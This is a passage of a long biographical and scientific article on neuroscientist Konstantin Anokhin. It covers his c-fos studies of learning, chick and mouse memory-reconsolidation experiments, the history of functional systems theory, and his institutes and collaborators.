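# Konstantin Anokhin: Russian neuroscientist of memory and author of the cognitome theory

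## Training in Moscow and the school of Pyotr Anokhin

Konstantin Vladimirovich Anokhin is a Russian neuroscientist who studies how brains form, keep and change memories. He directs the Institute for Advanced Brain Studies at Moscow State University and is a full member of the Russian Academy of Sciences. In the late 1980s his group found that learning switches on a gene called c-fos in the brains of rats, and neuroscientists now routinely use such genes to find the cells that took part in an experience. His later work is more speculative. He told the science news outlet Scientific Russia that brain research needs a basic theory of how the self is built, forms and works. He proposes that the mind is a "cognitome", a network of groups of nerve cells. Both the experiments and the theory grew out of a school of physiology that his grandfather, Pyotr Anokhin, founded in Moscow.

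Konstantin Anokhin is a professor and a doctor of medical sciences, according to *Anokhin, Konstantin Vladimirovich*, his profile on Math-Net.Ru, a Russian index of scientific publications. The doctor of sciences is the higher of Russia's two research degrees and usually requires a second, larger dissertation some years after the candidate of sciences, which is roughly equivalent to a PhD. By 2009 he headed the laboratory of the neurobiology of memory at the P. K. Anokhin Institute of Normal Physiology in Moscow ("normal" physiology is the study of how a healthy body works). The laboratory had been studying memory for more than twenty years when the journal *Economic Strategies* interviewed Anokhin (2010) in *The Last Great Frontier of the Life Sciences*.

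### The institute and its namesake

Pyotr Anokhin (1898–1974) established his school before the institute that now houses it was founded. He took the chair of normal physiology at the First Moscow Medical Institute in 1955, and over the next two decades he gathered laboratories around it that formally belonged to other organizations. *How the Research Institute of Normal Physiology Named after P.K. Anokhin Was Established* (Sherstnev, 2024) lists a bionics laboratory under the Ministry of the Electronics Industry, a laboratory of embryonic development under an institute of obstetrics and, from around 1970, a laboratory for the neurophysiology of learning at the Institute of Psychology. Colleagues called the group the Sechenov Institute of Physiology, though no such institute legally existed. Its foreign visitors included Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, and the American brain researcher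 Karl Pribram.

Pyotr had wanted a proper institute since the early 1960s, and the Academy of Medical Sciences finally backed him at the end of 1973. He died on 5 March 1974, six weeks before the government ordered the institute's creation. It was named after him that October and opened in January 1975, partly in the building that Moscow University had put up for physiology in 1893. Its first director, Pyotr's pupil Konstantin Sudakov, stayed for more than 35 years. The Academy made further development of Pyotr's theory one of the institute's main tasks, and Konstantin Anokhin did his memory experiments there under Sudakov. In 2023 the science ministry merged the institute with a pharmacology institute.

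### From reflexes to results

The theory grew out of Pyotr Anokhin's disagreement with the reflex as an account of behavior. In a reflex, a stimulus excites a sense organ, the excitation travels through the nervous system to a muscle or gland, and the sequence ends with the response. Ivan Pavlov had extended this scheme to learning by showing that a dog that repeatedly hears a signal before being fed begins to salivate at the signal. Pyotr Anokhin joined Pavlov's laboratory in 1922 and came to think that the scheme stopped one step too early, because an animal acts to get something and the scheme did not include whether the animal got it.

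*P. K. Anokhin is the founder of theory of functional systems* (Lapkin, Kiryushin and Kozeevskaya, 2018) traces the idea to experiments of the early 1930s in Nizhny Novgorod. Pyotr trained an animal to associate a signal with a particular reinforcement, such as a certain food, and then switched the reinforcement without warning. The switch should matter little if the signal only triggers a response, so if the animal treats the new food as wrong, its nervous system must already have held the properties of the old one. Pyotr concluded that such an advance model exists, and called it "anticipated excitation" at first and the "acceptor of the result of action" from 1955.

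In 1935 Pyotr Anokhin gave the first definition of a functional system: a set of scattered elements of body and brain that work together to reach one useful result. Elements belong to the system only while they contribute to that result, so a forearm muscle, a patch of the retina and a group of cells that store a memory can form one system now and each be part of many others an hour later. Some functional systems stay inside the body, like the one that keeps blood pressure steady. Others involve behaviour, and Pyotr worked out a fixed order of stages for these. A person reaching for a cup of tea goes through all of them.

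The sequence starts with what Pyotr called afferent synthesis, which combines four kinds of incoming ("afferent") signal. The first is a need, in this case thirst. The second is memory, including the fact that the cup was full ten minutes ago and that its handle is safe to hold when the sides are hot. The third is the surroundings, where the cup stands to the right behind a pile of papers and the left hand is holding a telephone. The fourth, usually present, is a trigger that determines when to act, such as a glimpse of the cup. None of the four is enough alone. The same glimpse leads to nothing in a person who is not thirsty, and thirst leads to a different movement when the cup is on the other side.

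The decision comes next. The person could put down the telephone, stand up, or wait. The synthesis favours reaching around the papers to the handle with the right hand, and the nervous system suppresses the other options. A programme of commands to the muscles then forms alongside the acceptor, the model of what success will feel like: a smooth handle, a certain weight, warmth at the lips, and the taste of tea.

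As the hand moves, signals about the actual result return to the acceptor from the skin, muscles, eyes and tongue. Pyotr wrote about this return flow in 1935 and from 1952 called it "reverse afferentation"; engineers would call it feedback. If the signals match the acceptor's prediction, the person drinks, the thirst fades and the system dissolves. If the handle is slippery, the mismatch is small and the fingers tighten. If the cup is empty, the mismatch is larger, because the expected weight is missing and the cup flies up. The person stops and looks into the cup, and a new synthesis begins with the memory that the cup is empty. The person may then walk to the kettle.

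Sudakov later divided all behaviour into units of this kind, each running from a need to its satisfaction. He calls them "systemoquanta" in *Informational Aspects of the Systemic Organisation of Mental Activity*.

The theory's political history does not show how good it is. At a state-run session on Pavlov's legacy in 1950, critics accused Pyotr of revising Pavlov's materialist doctrine, and he lost his posts and spent two years teaching in Ryazan. In 1972 he won the Lenin Prize. Lapkin and colleagues write that world science widely recognises the theory, but they were writing a birthday tribute, and Lapkin holds a physiology chair at the successor of the Ryazan institute where Pyotr taught. The idea of feedback has certainly lasted. A harder problem is that the theory's stages describe what any goal-seeking device has to do. A thermostat also holds a desired value, measures the actual one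 and corrects the difference. The important claim for brain research is physiological, that identifiable cells carry the expected result before it arrives. Swapping foods can support that claim only indirectly, so testing it required examining the cells themselves.

### The search among single neurons

A neuron, or nerve cell, receives signals from other neurons at contact points called synapses. When these signals excite it enough, it "fires", sending a brief electrical pulse down a long fibre to other cells. A fine wire placed next to a neuron picks up these pulses, so a researcher can monitor a single cell while an awake animal behaves normally.

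Pyotr's last publication in his lifetime, in 1974, dealt with how a single neuron combines its inputs. Vyacheslav Shvyrkov (1940–1994) extended this question to behaviour. Most physiologists presented a stimulus and asked which neurons responded, but Shvyrkov and his colleagues let the animal perform learned acts and asked during which act a given neuron fired. A cell that fires each time the animal goes for the food, whatever path it takes, may belong to the system for obtaining food, while one that follows the bend of a single joint probably has a more local role.

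*Reflection of the Structure of Memory in the Activity of System-Specific Neurons* (1991) is a good example of this work. The experimenters taught animals to obtain food in a chamber and recorded neurons specialised for the separate acts of that routine. The activity of these neurons matched both the structure of the visible behaviour and the history of how the animal had learned it. Two animals with the same routine could therefore differ in their neuronal activity because they had learned it by different steps. The paper equates this record of learning with the animal's "subjective experience". In the Shvyrkov school, the phrase refers to an individual's accumulated dealings with the world. The recordings provide evidence about that, but not about whether the animal feels anything.

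In 1986 Shvyrkov built these findings into what he called system-evolutionary theory. Sozinov, Svarnik and colleagues, who work in the laboratory that still carries his name at the Institute of Psychology, conclude that if all behaviour aims at a goal, brain activity has to be understood in relation to future events. This research continues in Moscow. Svarnik's doctoral thesis, *Psychophysiological Regularities of the Reactivation and Reorganisation of Individual Experience in Learning* (2025), examines how old experience changes when an animal learns something new. Her adviser, Yuri Alexandrov, had earlier set out the joint programme of physiologists and psychologists in a volume from the two institutes. His *Theory of Functional Systems and Systemic Psychophysiology* begins with Pavlov's remark that only one thing in life really interests us, our mental content.

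In the 2010 interview, Konstantin Anokhin said that several Soviet laboratories had shown in the 1970s that neurons become active before an organism acts. He presented this as part of the groundwork for devices that let a monkey or a paralysed patient move a machine by intention alone. If the cells that fire before a lever press are known, a computer can read their activity and move a mechanical arm before the muscles act. This reasoning is sound, but it is doubtful that the Soviet laboratories were first, because the American physiologist Edward Evarts had already recorded neurons in the motor cortex of monkeys that fired before a hand movement in the mid-1960s. Early firing is also ambiguous evidence for functional systems, since it could represent the expected result, as the theory requires, or simply the command to the muscles. To separate the two, an experimenter has to keep the result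 constant while the movement varies, and repeat this for many cells.

That last condition was the main obstacle. Anokhin (2020), in *Brain and cognitive information*, told a Korean-Russian science meeting that each functional system consists of millions of active neurons distributed over the brain. A wire electrode can sample only a tiny fraction of them. A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons. Suppose that one million belong to the system for some learned act, and that a laboratory records 700 cells at random. By this rough calculation, about ten of the recorded cells should belong to the system. That may be enough to show that the system exists, but it gives almost no idea of the system's extent, which regions it joins, or how it differs from the system for another act. In practice the sample is not random either, because researchers have to choose in advance where to place the wire,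 so they miss cells in unexpected places.

### A chemical trace of learning

Konstantin Anokhin got around this problem by drawing on a different field, the chemistry of memory. His approach depends on two ideas, consolidation and gene expression. He described their history in a lecture to students of neural computing, *Long-Term Memory in the Nervous System* (Anokhin, 2009).

Consolidation is the process by which a new memory becomes stable. The German psychologists Georg Müller and Alfons Pilzecker named it in 1900. They had people learn a list of nonsense syllables and, seconds later, a second list. A day afterwards, memory for the first list was worse by more than half. This did not happen when the second list came six minutes after the first, so something in those minutes had made the memory harder to disturb. Researchers now also use the word for a much slower change, in which a memory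 comes to rely less on the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, and more on parts of the cortex, the brain's outer layer.

A gene is a stretch of DNA that usually holds the instructions for a protein. Nearly every cell in the body has the same genes but uses only some of them at any moment. To use a gene, the cell copies it into a related molecule, RNA, and builds the protein from the copy. This process is called gene expression, or, in everyday terms, switching a gene on.

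In the early 1960s several American groups connected the two ideas by giving animals antibiotics that block the production of RNA or protein. Animals that received the drug before training could still remember for a short time, but their long-term memory failed. The drugs worked only within a short window around the training, much like Müller and Pilzecker's second list. Later experiments found the same pattern in molluscs, insects, fish, birds and mammals. The method was imprecise, because a drug that stops protein production disrupts many processes in a cell besides those involved in memory, and for a long time nobody knew which genes were involved.

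The finding had another use for researchers trained in the theory of functional systems. If neurons must switch on genes to store an experience, each neuron that does so carries a chemical trace of it for a while. A researcher can stain slices of the whole brain for that trace and see the marked cells wherever they are, without guessing where to place an electrode. Staining locates far more cells than electrodes can record, but it gives only one picture, taken after the animal's death. Unlike electrode recordings, that picture doesn't show the order in which the cells fired.

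Konstantin Anokhin stayed close to his grandfather's school in how he interpreted maps of marked cells. In the same lecture he insisted that whenever researchers see genes switch on during learning, they must ask which functional systems the neurons belonged to. A stain for a single gene looks the same in cells of an old system that has just failed, such as the one based on expecting a full cup, and in cells joining a new system that will get the result under the changed conditions.

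## Genes switched on by learning and memories changed by recall

Anokhin's group stained for c-fos, an immediate early gene, which a cell switches on within minutes of a strong or new signal, before other genes respond. In neurons the signal is usually glutamate, the brain's main excitatory transmitter. When enough glutamate reaches a neuron at once, channels in its membrane open and calcium flows in. The calcium activates a chain of enzymes, which then activate proteins already sitting on the DNA next to c-fos, including CREB. The cell then starts copying the gene into RNA. It can respond this fast because every part of the chain is already in place.

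The RNA peaks about 30 minutes after the neuron becomes active, and the protein, Fos, peaks after one to two hours, according to *Delay eyeblink conditioning performance and brain-wide c-Fos expression in male and female mice*. Fos pairs with another protein in the nucleus and changes the activity of other genes. It also shuts off its own gene. Most resting neurons have little or no c-fos activity, according to *Neural substrates involved in the cognitive information processing in teleost fish*, so a stained cell stands out.

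Neurons also receive glutamate during a well-practised act, yet c-fos usually stays off. Nikolaev and colleagues (1992), in *C-fos protooncogene expression in rat brain after long-term training of two-way active avoidance reaction*, studied rats that had to cross to the other half of a box at a signal to avoid a shock. A single training session strongly raised c-fos RNA. After long training, when the rats had stopped improving, the researchers could no longer detect any. When they then added a noise to the familiar signal, darkness, the rats improved further and c-fos came back on. So the cells could still make the RNA, but the familiar situation had stopped triggering it.

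Nobody has fully explained this difference. One likely reason is that surprising events release other transmitters, such as noradrenaline, which add to the effect of glutamate inside the cell. The c-fos response to a repeated stressor also fades, while a new stressor still produces a strong one. In Pyotr Anokhin's terms, c-fos comes on when the result doesn't match the prediction. That fits the rat data, but it leaves open whether c-fos marks learning or only surprise.

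### Rats and chicks

Anokhin's first result came in 1989, when he, N. E. Maleeva and colleagues reported in the Soviet journal *Genetika* that c-fos expression rose in the cerebral cortex of rats during learning. But a rat in training also sees lights, runs and gets frightened, and any of these could switch the gene on. At about the same time, another group tested this by training rats to tell a bright place from a dark one. *Accumulation of c-fos mRNA in rat hippocampus during acquisition of a brightness discrimination* attributes the early rise in c-fos to the complex stimuli, because the rise also appeared after "pseudotraining", a procedure with similar stimuli but nothing consistent to learn.

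Anokhin then worked with Steven Rose, a neurobiologist at the Open University in England who studied memory in newly hatched chicks. In 1991 they published two papers on immediate early genes in the chick forebrain. Both are among Anokhin's most cited, according to Exaly's publication list *Konstantin V Anokhin* (2024). Chicks are practical to study because they learn quickly, their skulls are soft enough to inject through, and an experimenter can train 60 of them in one session.

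*The Chick as a Model for the Study of the Cellular Mechanisms* (Mileusnic and Rose, 2010) describes Rose's standard task, which uses a bitter bead. A day-old chick first pecks a small dry white bead. The experimenter then offers a larger chrome or coloured bead coated with methyl anthranilate, which is bitter but harmless. The chick pecks it within ten seconds, shakes its head and wipes its bill. For at least two days it avoids a dry bead of the same kind but still pecks at beads of other colours. Control chicks peck a dry or water-coated bead and go on pecking it. About 80% of a hatch learn the task. Diluting the methyl anthranilate to a tenth shortens the avoidance to about eight hours.

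The whole experience takes seconds, which suits the study of genes that respond quickly. In the minutes after the peck, c-fos and a related gene, c-jun, become active. Rose's laboratory traced the chemical response to the intermediate medial mesopallium (IMM), which is roughly comparable to association cortex in mammals, and the medial striatum, which lies deeper in the forebrain.

In 1996 Mileusnic, Anokhin and Rose injected chicks with short strands of DNA that stick to c-fos RNA and keep cells from making Fos. The chicks then failed to remember the bitter bead. This is better evidence than a stain because it suggests that the memory needs Fos. But the injection affects every cell it reaches, so the experiment can't show which cells hold the memory.

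### What a marked cell shows

Experiments at Cambridge took particular care to separate learning from its side effects. *Molecular mechanisms of memory in imprinting* (Solomonia and McCabe, 2015) reviews research on imprinting, the process by which a chick becomes attached to an object it sees soon after hatching. McCabe and Gabriel Horn showed chicks a rotating, lit object for an hour while the birds ran towards it in a wheel. They then showed each chick this object and a new one in turn, and measured the share of its running towards the familiar one. A score of 50% meant the chick had no preference and so showed no sign of learning.

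Chicks with higher scores had more Fos-positive cells in the IMM. At a score of 50%, the fitted line gave the same number of cells as in chicks kept in the dark. Running in the wheel and looking at the object were therefore not enough to raise Fos in this region.

The correlation could still arise because chicks that always have more Fos learn better. McCabe and Horn tested this by comparing how much Fos levels varied in trained and untrained chicks. If training did not change Fos levels, the trained chicks would have the same range of levels as untrained ones. Splitting them into good and poor learners would then partly sort them by Fos, so levels should vary less within each half than among the untrained chicks. They varied more in both halves, and McCabe and Horn concluded that learning raises Fos.

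This result makes c-fos a good marker of learning in the IMM under these conditions, but it doesn't show that every marked cell stores the memory. The marked cells in the IMM were inhibitory neurons, which dampen the activity of other neurons, and they may help form the memory without carrying its content. *Current Opinion on the Use of c-Fos in Neuroscience* describes Fos as a reliable marker of cell activation but calls its exact role in the nervous system unclear.

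The c-fos research is linked to the electrode studies of Shvyrkov's school. Svarnik, Anokhin and Aleksandrov (2003), in *Distribution of Behaviorally Specialized Neurons and Expression of Transcription Factor c-Fos*, suggested that a region with more c-fos activity during learning may be one where more neurons are becoming specialised for the new behaviour. To check this, researchers have to count the cells that express c-fos and the specialised cells in the same region, but even a perfect match would only be a correlation. To show that the marked cells store a memory, researchers have to switch them on or off and see what the animal remembers. Susumu Tonegawa's laboratory at MIT did this in 2012 by using light to reactivate mouse hippocampal cells that had expressed c-fos during a frightening experience. The light made the mice freeze in a box where nothing bad had happened to them.

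### Remind, block, test

Anokhin's other main line of experiments concerns what happens to a memory when an animal recalls it. Reconsolidation is the idea that recall makes a consolidated memory vulnerable again, so the brain has to stabilise it a second time.

In the experiment, the researcher trains an animal, waits until the memory is stable, reminds the animal of the training, blocks protein production around the time of the reminder, and later tests the memory. One control group gets the reminder and a harmless injection, and another gets the drug with no reminder. The second control matters most, because if the drug harms the memory without a reminder, the harm cannot be attributed to recall.

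*Enhancement of fear memory by retrieval through reconsolidation* (Fukushima, Zhang and colleagues, 2014) showed that recall can strengthen a fear memory in mice. The mice got a shock when they walked from a light compartment into a dark one. A day later, as a reminder, the researchers put them back in the light compartment, and the mice waited about 400 seconds on average before entering the dark one. Right after the reminder, some mice received anisomycin, which blocks protein production. Two days later, mice without the drug waited about 1,550 seconds, while those given the drug waited less than before. In mice that had no reminder, the drug made no difference.

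A reminder can also teach an animal something new. If no harm follows the signal, the animal may learn that the signal is now safe, which could cause a later loss of fear. The researchers avoided this problem with the mice by removing them as soon as they entered the dark compartment. Similarly, the reminder in the chick experiments is a dry bead, and researchers exclude any chick that pecks it, so the remaining chicks never learn that it no longer tastes bitter.

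O. O. Litvin and Anokhin published their version in English in 2000. They trained day-old chicks on the bitter bead and reminded them 2, 24 or 48 hours later. Five minutes before the reminder, they injected cycloheximide, another blocker of protein production, into the brain. They tested the chicks at intervals from half an hour to two days afterwards. The chicks lost the memory temporarily, and the loss was shorter when the memory was older at the reminder. Litvin and Anokhin took this as a sign that the memory was still gradually strengthening during its first two days.

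Anokhin, Anna Tiunova and Rose followed this up in a 2002 paper on the effects of reminders, with the question "reconsolidation or retrieval deficit" in its title. They used anisomycin and 2-deoxygalactose, which disrupts the attachment of a sugar to finished proteins. Tiunova, Bezriadnov and Anokhin later wrote in *Non-competitive NMDA antagonist MK-801 prevents memory reconsolidation impairment* (2024) that the loss was visible for up to five hours after the reminder and had faded by 24 hours. Without a reminder, the same drugs had no effect two hours after training.

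Because the memory came back without new training, the drug can't have erased it, and the chicks had only temporarily lost access to it. This weakens the simplest account of reconsolidation, in which blocking the second stabilisation destroys the memory. The basic observation still holds, since the drug and the reminder together had an effect that neither had alone.

The two-hour interval is a weakness, though. Mileusnic and Rose describe two waves of protein production after training on this task, one within the first hour and another about four to six hours later, both necessary for lasting memory. A reminder at two hours falls between them, so it may have disturbed the unfinished original consolidation instead of reopening a settled memory. The 24- and 48-hour reminders are better tests, and the loss after them was shorter.

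The 2024 study shows how hard the chemistry is to interpret. It used 477 chicks, with a reminder two hours after training and a test two hours after that. The person testing each chick did not know its group. MK-801, a drug that blocks one type of glutamate receptor, impaired memory when given before the reminder. So did each of three drugs that interfere with protein production or processing. But chicks given MK-801 together with one of these drugs remembered normally.

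MK-801 alone causes amnesia, which the usual explanation doesn't account for. On that explanation, MK-801 keeps the reminder from destabilising the memory, so the other drug has nothing to disrupt. Tiunova, Bezriadnov and Anokhin suggest that MK-801 blocks both the destabilising and the later restabilising. They also discuss a proposal by V. P. Nikitin and colleagues that amnesia is an active process that needs new proteins. If so, the second drug would stop MK-801 from causing amnesia. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these two explanations.

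Amnesia caused by drugs given at the time of learning poses a similar puzzle, because it can be reversed. Radyushkin and Anokhin (1999), in *Recovery of memory in chicks after disruption during learning*, found that a reminder could bring back a memory lost to a drug that blocks protein synthesis. Anokhin's group later found that the early genes c-fos and Egr-1 became active during such recoveries in brain regions involved in the original learning.

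He eventually gave up the idea of erasure. He told Scientific Russia that he first assumed each new trace replaced the old one, but seemingly erased memories kept returning, within about a day in chickens and about two weeks in mice. Fukushima and colleagues still found a loss seven days after the reminder, but by this timetable that is too early to tell whether it was permanent. Anokhin now proposes that recall under new conditions adds another copy of the memory, which suppresses the older ones. If a drug stops the new copy from forming, the old ones stay suppressed for a while and the animal appears to have forgotten. This would explain both the loss and the recovery, but so would a single trace that is temporarily hard to reach. Anokhin says he has no good explanation for why memories return on their own.

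### Who was first

In his 2010 interview with *Economic Strategies*, Anokhin said that in the late 1980s his group found genes that switch on in brain cells during memorising, and published the finding without patenting it. He said that American colleagues at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory already knew which genes these were when they worked out the chain of signals that activates them, and that they patented the chain as a target for memory drugs. Anokhin complained that his laboratory now had to take this patent into account although it had discovered the mechanism first.

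With the 1989 rat paper, his group was among the first, and perhaps the very first, to report that learning raises c-fos. Others had laid the groundwork. American researchers had shown by 1988 that neural activity switches c-fos on in the brain, and Philip Goelet, Eric Kandel and colleagues had proposed in 1986 that long-term memory depends on early genes. Kaczmarek, a Polish neurobiologist who found raised c-fos after several kinds of training, traces the broader thinking to the first half of the 1980s. The signalling chain is a separate discovery, because showing that a gene comes on during learning doesn't identify the proteins that switched it on.

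His claim about recalled memories is weaker. Asked whether unwanted memories could be erased completely, he said that it varied, that his group had discovered the possibility in the mid-1990s, and that French and then American scientists found it soon after. But published evidence dates back to 1968, when James Misanin, Ralph Miller and Donald Lewis reported in *Science* that rats lost an established memory if they received an electroconvulsive shock just after a reminder. In 1982 Judge and Quartermain described amnesia in mice after a memory was reactivated. In 1995 Summers, Crowe and Ng reported temporary memory loss after a reminder in day-old chicks, which Anokhin also used.

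The French work he probably meant is Przybyslawski and Sara's 1997 paper, which has "reconsolidation" in its title. The American work is almost certainly the 2000 paper by Karim Nader, Glenn Schafe and Joseph LeDoux, who blocked protein production in the amygdala, a region central to fear, after rats recalled a fear memory. Anokhin's paper with Litvin appeared in English the same year, in a journal of translated Russian articles, and cites the 1968, 1982, 1995 and 1997 papers. His laboratory may well have seen the effect before Sara's laboratory published it, but his was not the first to publish, and the memory loss it reported was temporary. By 2010 that result had been in print for a decade, so his statement in the interview that experimenters could selectively erase old memories went beyond his own data.

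### Recall after an hour and after a day

A later study of imprinting combined the two lines of work by using c-fos to map recall. It was already known that damage to the IMM within three hours of imprinting destroys the memory, but that some hours later another, unidentified part of the brain can support it. In *Mapping the Neural Substrates of Recent and Remote Visual Imprinting Memory*, Tiunova, Komissarova and Anokhin (2019) set out to find that part.

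Chicks saw a rotating lit box for 60 minutes. Ten of them saw it again for 20 minutes an hour later, and another ten did so a day later. The researchers removed the chicks' brains immediately afterwards and counted the cells containing c-fos RNA in six regions. For comparison, nine chicks saw the box for the first time, nine had only the 60-minute viewing, and eight stayed in the dark.

| Region | Box seen for the first time | Recall after 1 hour | Recall after 24 hours |
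|---|---|---|---|
| IMM | raised | not raised | raised |
| Medio-rostral nidopallium/mesopallium | raised | not raised | raised |
| Hyperpallium densocellulare | raised | not raised | raised |
| Medial striatum | raised | raised | raised |
| Dorsocaudal nidopallium | raised | raised | raised |
| Hippocampus | raised | not raised | not raised |

Movement can't explain this pattern. Chicks seeing the box for the first time turned the wheel about 17 times on average, compared with 91 and 113 in the two recall groups. Yet they had the highest c-fos levels. Tiunova and colleagues conclude that recall after a day involves a wider set of regions and that some of these may belong to the missing second memory system.

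A region's c-fos level on the map doesn't reliably show whether the memory depends on that region. Cells in the IMM showed no rise in c-fos at one hour, although damage studies show that the memory depends on the IMM at that age, and electrodes have picked up strong responses there at about the same time. One reason may be leftover Fos from the training, since Fos shuts off its own gene. The one-hour recall session began two hours after the start of training, the same point at which McCabe and Horn had found raised Fos in the IMM. In the medial striatum, c-fos was raised at both times, but damage there doesn't stop chicks from approaching the imprinted object. Tiunova and colleagues therefore call for damage experiments to test the regions on their map.

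The comparison also lacks chicks that saw a new object a day after training, so it can't separate memory of the box from a one-day-old chick's response to any object. Cherepov, Tiunova and Anokhin included such a group in *The power of innate* (2022). Chicks shown either a familiar or an unfamiliar object had higher c-fos activity across many brain regions than chicks kept in the dark. Widespread c-fos activity during a second viewing is therefore not by itself a sign of recall.

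### Traumatic memories in people

In 2010 Anokhin suggested that doctors could bring out a traumatic memory and selectively destroy it with a drug. He recalled proposing the name "letargens" for such drugs, after Lethe, the river of forgetting, over dinner in London in 1994. He also expected drugs that act on signals inside the cell to change memory without disturbing communication between neurons. This is plausible, but cells use the same signals for many other jobs. Mileusnic and Rose point out that drugs that improve memory in well-controlled animal experiments have repeatedly failed to do so in clinical trials.

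The human evidence on reconsolidation is mixed. Treanor (2017) notes that numerous laboratories failed to disrupt recalled memories, even with methods similar to those of the successful studies. Researchers now think the effect depends on how long the reminder lasts and on how old and strong the memory is. These limits may be real, but they make the theory harder to test, because almost any failure can be attributed to the wrong kind of reminder.

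In one of the best-known human studies, Matthew Walker and colleagues reported in 2003 that people who recalled a finger-tapping sequence and then learned another became worse at the first. Tom Hardwicke and colleagues expected to reproduce this result but could not. Hardwicke told Discover's *Does Memory Reconsolidation Exist?* that the failure did not disprove the theory but that "a significant crack has appeared in its foundations". *Reminder dependent alterations in long term declarative memory* (2023) reports that a visual task after a reminder impaired people's recall of a list of images but not of foreign vocabulary, and leaves open whether reconsolidation was involved. The Psychonomic Society's *A reconsideration of reconsolidation* accepts that reminders can lead to amnesia but concludes that clinicians cannot yet reliably use this to erase patients' fears.

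Anokhin's later remarks fit this evidence better. He told Scientific Russia that a single intervention during recall is unlikely to remove an old memory. He also thinks that recall makes a memory changeable only when something about the situation is new, and that the novelty probably has to concern the same part of the person's life. For example, someone troubled by a relationship at school might need a new experience connected with the school, perhaps starting from a class photograph. He said he did not know whether this would work. Recall also carries a risk, since in Fukushima's mice a reminder without the drug made the fear stronger.

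Anokhin distinguishes the memory of a traumatic event from post-traumatic stress disorder. Someone badly bitten by a dog may come to fear sudden noises and other things unconnected with dogs. This wider reaction develops gradually, and he thinks it needs a different treatment from the memory of the bite.

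## Laboratories, institutes, collaborators and honours

Anokhin's posts have mostly overlapped. He still ran the memory laboratory at the Institute of Normal Physiology in 2010. By May 2013 he also headed the division of neurophysiology and cognitive sciences at the Kurchatov Institute, a national research centre in Moscow that grew out of the Soviet nuclear programme. The magazine *V mire nauki* interviewed him in that role under the title *Codes of the Brain's Library of Babel*. His third affiliation was with Moscow State University. *Cognitive Tagging of Neurons* (Ivashkina, Vorobyeva and colleagues, 2018), a paper from his group, lists the memory laboratory, the Kurchatov Institute and the university's Center for Neural and Cognitive Sciences.

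The university's Institute for Advanced Brain Studies appeared between that paper and early 2020. Its name is on Anokhin's slides for the Nonlinear Waves meeting in Nizhny Novgorod, which opened on 29 February 2020. The institute seems to have started small. Its programme for the university's Lomonosov Readings that March lists four talks by eight people, at least two of whom, the physicists Alexander Gorsky and Sergei Nechaev, also worked elsewhere. The university named Anokhin as the institute's director in 2021. In August 2025 he gave a talk with Tagir Aushev, *What is the Future of Neuroscience in Russia*, but the university's record of it doesn't give his post, so it doesn't show whether he still leads the institute.

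By 2010 he was a corresponding member, the lower of two ranks, of both the Russian Academy of Sciences and the then-separate Academy of Medical Sciences. The March 2020 programme and Math-Net.Ru both list him as an academician, the title held by full members.

### Kovalchuk's centre at the Kurchatov Institute

The name of the Kurchatov Institute's NBICS centre goes back to an American forecast. In the early 2000s the US National Science Foundation and Department of Commerce sponsored a study that identified nano, bio, info and cogno as the four technologies of the future. Anokhin told *Economic Strategies* that the study's experts considered cogno, technology based on how the brain produces thought, the least developed and most promising of the four, and expected it to dominate by 2020. Mikhail Kovalchuk, the physicist who headed the Kurchatov Institute, founded a centre for all four and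 added the social sciences.

Anokhin used the problem of consciousness to explain the centre's purpose. He said a philosopher or psychologist can't solve it without knowing how the brain works. A cell biologist knows many of the facts but isn't an expert in the philosophy of mind, and a mathematician who could write the theory doesn't know the facts. In ordinary joint projects, he said, each specialist stays within their own field. Kovalchuk wanted a place where specialists would work together on one problem for long enough to change how they thought, which Anokhin said could take years.

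The neuroscience division's first task was to develop ways of seeing the brain as a network. Anokhin said its biologists worked with materials scientists on sensors of nerve activity, with nuclear physicists on scans of brain structure, and with mathematicians on models. His publication list on Neurotree, a database of researchers, includes a 2020 paper on a sensor called FGCaMP7. The sensor is an improved version of a fungus-based protein, and its glow changes with the calcium level in a cell. Calcium rises when a neuron fires, so researchers can use a microscope to see the firing as changes in brightness.

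In 2010 Anokhin argued that Russian neuroscience could not catch up with foreign laboratories by doing the same things, and should aim at least five to seven years ahead of current trends. The division's methods only partly met this standard.

### Glowing, transparent and controllable brains

In 2013, the best human brain scanners could resolve about a cubic millimetre, a volume of cortex that can hold 80,000 cells. Scans therefore showed which regions were active, but not which cells. To identify the active cells, Anokhin used the gene c-fos as a switch. Geneticists can copy its regulatory sequence, which controls when a cell turns the gene on, and join it to a different gene. The cell then makes that gene's protein whenever it would have made Fos.

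If the other gene is for green fluorescent protein, neurons glow after a new experience. To see them deep in the brain, researchers have to make the tissue transparent. Brain tissue is opaque mainly because its water, fats and proteins bend light by different amounts, so light scatters where they meet. Clearing solutions reduce these differences. Anokhin's group developed one called LUMOS, which preserves the tissue's fluorescence, in what he calls the "Transparent Brain" project of 2003–2009. The group used it on whole mouse embryos and photographed them by shining a thin sheet of light from the side to illuminate one layer at a time.

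The Moscow group's paper, by Lazutkin and colleagues, appeared in 2008, a year after a German team under Hans-Ulrich Dodt published images of cleared whole mouse brains. The method became widespread only in the following decade.

In 2013 Anokhin described three further uses of the switch. The first would join the c-fos switch to the gene for the diphtheria toxin receptor, making only the active neurons vulnerable to the toxin, which is otherwise harmless to mice. An injection of the toxin would then destroy the whole network behind one experience and spare neighbouring neurons. The second would use a receptor for a substance that silences cells without killing them. The third would add a light-sensitive protein, so that each flash through an optical fibre made the marked cells fire once.

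He said his researchers could do all of this, but he gave no results. Other laboratories had already published some. In an experiment described in *Catching the engram*, Aleena Garner and colleagues gave mice a c-fos switch joined to a receptor that excites the cell when the animal receives a particular drug. They let the mice explore one box, which marked the cells active there, then gave them the drug and a foot shock together in a second box. Later the mice froze only when they were in the second box with the drug in them, so they had apparently learned to fear the second box combined with the artificially revived activity from the first. *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward*, a 2026 review, treats marking active neurons and then controlling them as an established method.

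Anokhin's group published its two main papers on marked cells in 2018 and 2021. Both deal with labelling and observing the cells, not controlling them.

### Fear memory with Ivashkina and Toropova

Olga Ivashkina and Ksenia Toropova co-authored both papers. The first paper describes a way to keep the glow from fading as the cell breaks down the fluorescent protein. In the researchers' mice, the c-fos switch controls an enzyme called Cre, which can cut out a piece of DNA. Every cell already has the gene for the green protein, but a stop signal in front of the gene keeps it off. Cre removes the signal only if the drug tamoxifen is present. The researchers therefore inject tamoxifen a day before the experience, and any neuron that then switches on c-fos stays green permanently.

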